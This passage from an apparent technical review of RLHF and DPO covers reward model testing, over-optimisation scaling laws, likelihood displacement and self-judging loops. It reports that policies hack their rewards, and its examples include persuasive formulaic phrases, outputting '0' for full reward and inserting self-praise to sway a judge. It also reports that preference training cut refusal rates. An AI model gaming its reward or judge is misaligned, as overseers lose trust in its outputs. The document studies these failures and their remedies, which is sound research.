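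Without a tested schedule for retraining the reward model, a developer can periodically have people compare a small sample of the current policy's responses and retrain the model when its accuracy on these comparisons drops. A fall in reward variance is a less certain signal, because it could mean either that the reward model no longer distinguishes between the policy's responses or that the policy has become more consistent.

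A newer policy checkpoint is not clearly a better starting point for the retrained reward model. When trained on the same combined data, reward models built on the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Tülu 3 8B scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2. Training on fresh comparisons probably matters more than starting from newer weights.

### Tests before reinforcement learning

A public benchmark can rule out bad reward models, as RewardBench 2 did with those trained on reversed preferences. Testing the rest on prompts from the planned training run is a sensible way to choose among them. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they rewrote more of the test prompts.

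Evidence is mixed on whether test responses should also come from the policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's tended to train it badly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own responses. The rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results was 0.65 with those responses and 0.61 with the original mixture, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n sampling, the original mixture did better.

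The two experiments may disagree because their reward models varied in different ways. Wen and colleagues' models differed mainly in how many training labels were wrong, and such random errors should lower accuracy on responses from any writer. Razin and colleagues' models were trained on responses from different writers. Testing on the policy's own responses is therefore probably most useful for comparing reward models trained on different data, as public ones usually are.

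The choice of pairs also matters. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got the most predictive results by comparing responses near the top of the quality range with responses from the middle, because PPO moves the policy towards the top. They also found that, with a fixed annotation budget, collecting more responses per prompt was more informative. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker subjects predicted the human votes better than its average did, possibly because training exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

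Measuring reward variance and harm-aware accuracy adds little work, because both need only a batch of responses from the starting policy, and the same batch can be used for every candidate reward model. Neither measure is reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing a reward model. If variance is high but accuracy is low, training quickly raises the wrong score. An accurate reward model with low variance may improve the policy too slowly to make good use of the training budget.

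The most direct test is to train a policy briefly with each of the remaining candidates and have people or an independent judge compare the resulting policies. Short runs favour reward models that bring quick gains, so they can miss errors that the policy learns to exploit only later. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea during training. Its method measures how often responses from each reward model's policy beat those of the policy in training, and uses these win rates to choose which policy to learn from. The method was tested only on summarisation with T5, an older family of language models.

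## Reward hacking when the two roles are separate or merged

A policy trained for long enough against a fixed reward model tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, so training first improves quality and then damages it. Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model, or when the policy judges its own answers.

### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human judges, so they didn't have to pay people to judge every policy. They called this model's score the gold score. The model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each smaller model and tracked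 the gold score.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-n score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the peak is at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples per prompt, and the gain is gone at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and loses its gain at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to $n=60{,}000$.

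Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A policy can also move far from its starting point in ways unrelated to reward.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the decline. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, selecting for a high score selects equally for reward and noise. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true reward, so true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. For it to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse on the responses the optimiser finds.

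Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

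$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A set of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. If $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the ceiling from about 4.5σ to 5.4σ and the largest worthwhile divergence from about 9.9 to 14.5 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. With the smallest reward model, the best gold score fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2=0.992$), $\log M$ almost as well (0.990) and $\sqrt{M}$ much less well (0.803). They tested only best-of-n and reweighted samples, so the rule still needs checking on policies trained by reinforcement learning. The number of comparisons also can't fully explain over-optimisation,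 since Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy over-optimise very differently.

### The same rise and fall without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, so reward hacking here has the looser meaning that outside judgements of the policy's quality eventually get worse as training moves it further from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for this in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a preference pair, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries.

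For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased. With a weak constraint, most policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

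Among models of the same size, the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward was almost unrelated to its win rate, so it was little help in finding the peak. The decline remained after correcting for response length, so longer summaries can't be the only cause.

In reinforcement learning, the policy exploits a reward model's mistakes by trying new responses and seeing how they score. DPO involves no such search, but its implicit reward and its policy are the same function, so if that function overrates a response absent from the data, the policy already produces it too often. The training comparisons do little to prevent this because many policies fit them equally well. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a single comparison between two sequences. Both sequences became less likely, and much of their probability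 went to sequences that were not in the data.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both probabilities shrink. Some of this is ordinary arithmetic. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0.$$

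Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble the model's own samples. Their average log-probability then falls as soon as training changes the policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, this average is −0.28 for the optimal policy, so a negative value does not indicate failure.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites work that concludes from this identity that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. That conclusion is too strong, because the identity applies to the reference model's samples as a whole, and preferred responses are selected from those samples. In the example, B and C both gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues also found that win rates initially improved as the average fell.

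The danger is that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

A simplified example with one-number representations shows how this can happen. Suppose each word's row in the unembedding matrix is a single number for how negative the word is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden representation in the direction of the difference between their rows, 1 − 2 = −1. A step of that size changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended,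 but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with preference data meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Their analysis traces the effect to pairs whose responses have similar hidden representations. Let $\mathbf{s}^+$ and $\mathbf{s}^-$ be the sums of the hidden representations along the preferred and rejected responses. The warning score is

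$$\langle\mathbf{s}^+,\mathbf{s}^-\rangle-\|\mathbf{s}^+\|^2.$$

Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding a term to the training objective that directly rewards preferred responses.

A second mechanism, the squeezing effect, comes from lowering the probability of responses that are already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why probabilities keep falling late in DPO training. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step lowers the last one's log-probability. The gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. After a step of size one, only the most likely token has gained probability, and the four probabilities are 0.683, 0.253, 0.062 and 0.002.

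In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response cancels this side effect only when it applies to the same next-token choice as the downward push on the rejected response. Once the two responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so nothing offsets the downward push. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens that push when the rejected response is already very unlikely.

Making preferred responses as likely as possible isn't a good target either. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that raising the probability of better responses, or widening the gap between better and worse ones, did not necessarily improve performance and could reduce it. Slightly lower probabilities tended to make outputs more varied and improve performance on unfamiliar tasks.

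### What a policy's score for its own responses measures

Since a DPO-trained policy is also a reward model, a developer might track progress by averaging its implicit reward over its own responses. But that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

by the definition of KL divergence. It is zero for an unchanged policy and positive for any other, so it measures how far the policy has moved and contains nothing about whether the move was an improvement.

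When a frozen policy $\pi$ does the scoring instead, the average implicit reward it gives to another policy $q$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. The second term penalizes $q$ for diverging from the scorer. The table shows both measures for the three-response example, in which the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average score from itself | Average score from the frozen optimal policy |
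|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Optimal policy | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Always writes A, the worst response | 0 | 0.36 | −0.68 |
| Always writes C, the best response | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.32 |

The policy that always writes the worst response is slightly better than the optimal one by its own score. The frozen scorer ranks all four policies correctly, but only because its implicit reward matches the true reward in this example.

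### When the writer is also the judge

This identity does not apply to written verdicts, but a model that judges its own answers tends to rate the kinds of mistakes it makes as correct, and training then reinforces them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested Qwen3-4B as its own judge on GSM8K. The model answered each problem, judged its answers without reference answers, and trained with DPO to prefer the ones it accepted. Zhou used an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and measured true accuracy with an exact-match check that was not used in training. Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to an average of 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

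Let $A$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-A)f-Am\;\le\;1-A,$$

so a weak policy leaves much more room for inflated scores than a strong one. In a test where the policy could reason before answering, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 percentage points. The dramatic result therefore belongs to tasks on which the policy usually fails.

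The judge's weights change along with the policy's, so the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou checked this by freezing the original judge. It too accepted more of the later wrong answers (89%) than of the earlier ones (65%), so the answers had become more convincing. Judges from other model families were also more likely to accept the later wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
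|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model as the policy | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

In a control run with the same algorithm, Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by three points and the gap barely changed, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

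Scores can diverge from human ratings even without training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) calls this divergence reward hacking and examines it in a model that repeatedly revises essays using scores and feedback from a second copy of itself.

#### Loops that improve before they fail

Self-judging can work very well for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write full solutions to GSM8K problems, then asked it whether each answer was correct. The reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training with the true answers achieved.

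When they continued training well beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". At the usual training length, results were similar whether the judge changed with the policy or was a frozen copy. Together with Zhou's frozen-judge test, this suggests that errors shared by the policy and the judge matter more than changes in the judge.

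The wording of the judging prompt can also determine whether a self-training loop works. *RLSR* (2025) used Qwen 2.5 7B to both solve and judge arithmetic puzzles. With some prompts, the rewards the model gave itself drifted from those of a formal checker. The researchers revised the prompt until the judge accepted few wrong answers, and self-training then worked. They needed correct verdicts to count those mistakes, so some outside information entered through the prompt.

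Other loops replace the judge with a vote. The policy answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that this should help as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to one, whether or not it is correct. If a policy gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, training it fully this way reduces its accuracy on that problem from 35% to zero.

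The policy can also learn to agree with itself on wrong answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science problems ended up giving "0" as its final answer to unrelated questions and earned the full reward. In the published examples, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning just before the "0".

*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a reworded version of it. In its experiments, voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still haven't settled when training without labels works.

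The self-rewarding experiments by Yuan and colleagues also produced real improvement, but they included only two rounds of self-judged training, so they don't show what would happen over a longer run. Lu and colleagues used outside data throughout URPO's training and warn that a model trained without it may exploit weaknesses in its own reward system.

### Remedies

#### Separate scorers and ensembles

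A separately trained scorer can work better than self-judging, as Lin and colleagues found when they labelled a Gemma policy's new responses. But separation doesn't prevent hacking, which still occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though every reward model was separate from the policy. In Rentschler and Roberts's tests, accuracy also peaked and then fell with two frozen judges from other model families. Separation helps to the extent that the scorer's mistakes differ from the policy's.

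Combining several judges has the same limitation. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges independently accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but they actually accept 36.5%. A policy that learns to write only plausible wrong answers raises this to 73%.

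Both groups found this weakness in practice. Training directly against the strict three-judge ensemble didn't solve Zhou's problem, and averaging four judges gave Rentschler and Roberts a smoother reward but the same late collapse. Earlier studies that Zhou cites found that ensembles of explicit reward models reduce hacking but don't eliminate it.

#### Fresh labels

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses addresses the cause more directly. The Pythia experiment described earlier supports using such responses but does not show whether repeated retraining delays the decline. Aouad and colleagues leave collecting comparisons during optimisation to future work. A self-judge that keeps changing is not being retrained in this sense, because nobody corrects its mistakes.

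#### Checkable answers

Giving the judge known answers is the best-supported remedy for reward hacking, and a few may be enough. Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and accuracy stayed stable through the extended run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithmic reward may explain this. Persuading the judge to raise its probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.095 to the reward. If the judge has the correct answer and lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.0001, the reward falls by about 9.1, nearly a hundred times as much. The experiment used only school mathematics, so a small share of checkable prompts might not protect unrelated tasks such as essay writing.

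*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a similar anchor to train a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent. The policy learned to insert praise for its own predictions, which raised the judge's scores. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise can't influence.

A judge can also do better without a reference answer if it has to solve the problem before evaluating the candidate. In Zhou's tests, a judge asked to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate. If the judge's answer is independent and it accepts only exact matches, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, which can happen no more often than it fails to solve the problem. When these verdicts were used as the training reward, the rate of accepting wrong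 answers stayed at zero. The method requires answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out most open-ended writing.

#### Stronger KL penalties

A strong enough KL penalty can keep the policy from reaching the point where the decline begins. Gao and colleagues found no further benefit from the penalty. At the same divergence, policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a larger $\beta$ likewise kept DPO-trained policies closer to the reference model and reduced over-optimisation, but too strong a constraint gave up some of the possible improvement.

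In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a strong constraint in offline training makes later online hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general chat comparisons, using constraint strengths ($\beta$) of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each policy on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured its true accuracy by exact matching. To measure hacking, they subtracted the relative change in true accuracy from the relative change in the reward models' score at each step, then added up the positive differences. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing $\beta$.

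With only three values, a steady increase would occur by chance one time in six. The paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs, and it covers only one model family. The strength of the online KL penalty also depended on $\beta$, so the policies differed in more than their offline training. The measure ignores periods when the gap was negative, meaning the reward models' score had risen less than true accuracy, and the gap was negative for most of the training.

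The proposed explanation is also weakly supported. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a larger $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But the three policies had nearly the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), which measures how spread out their token probabilities are. In the appendix proof meant to support their claim, they also derive the opposite result, that entropy rises with $\beta$. The experiment is a reason to test a conservatively trained policy again once online training begins, but not to prefer a smaller $\beta$.
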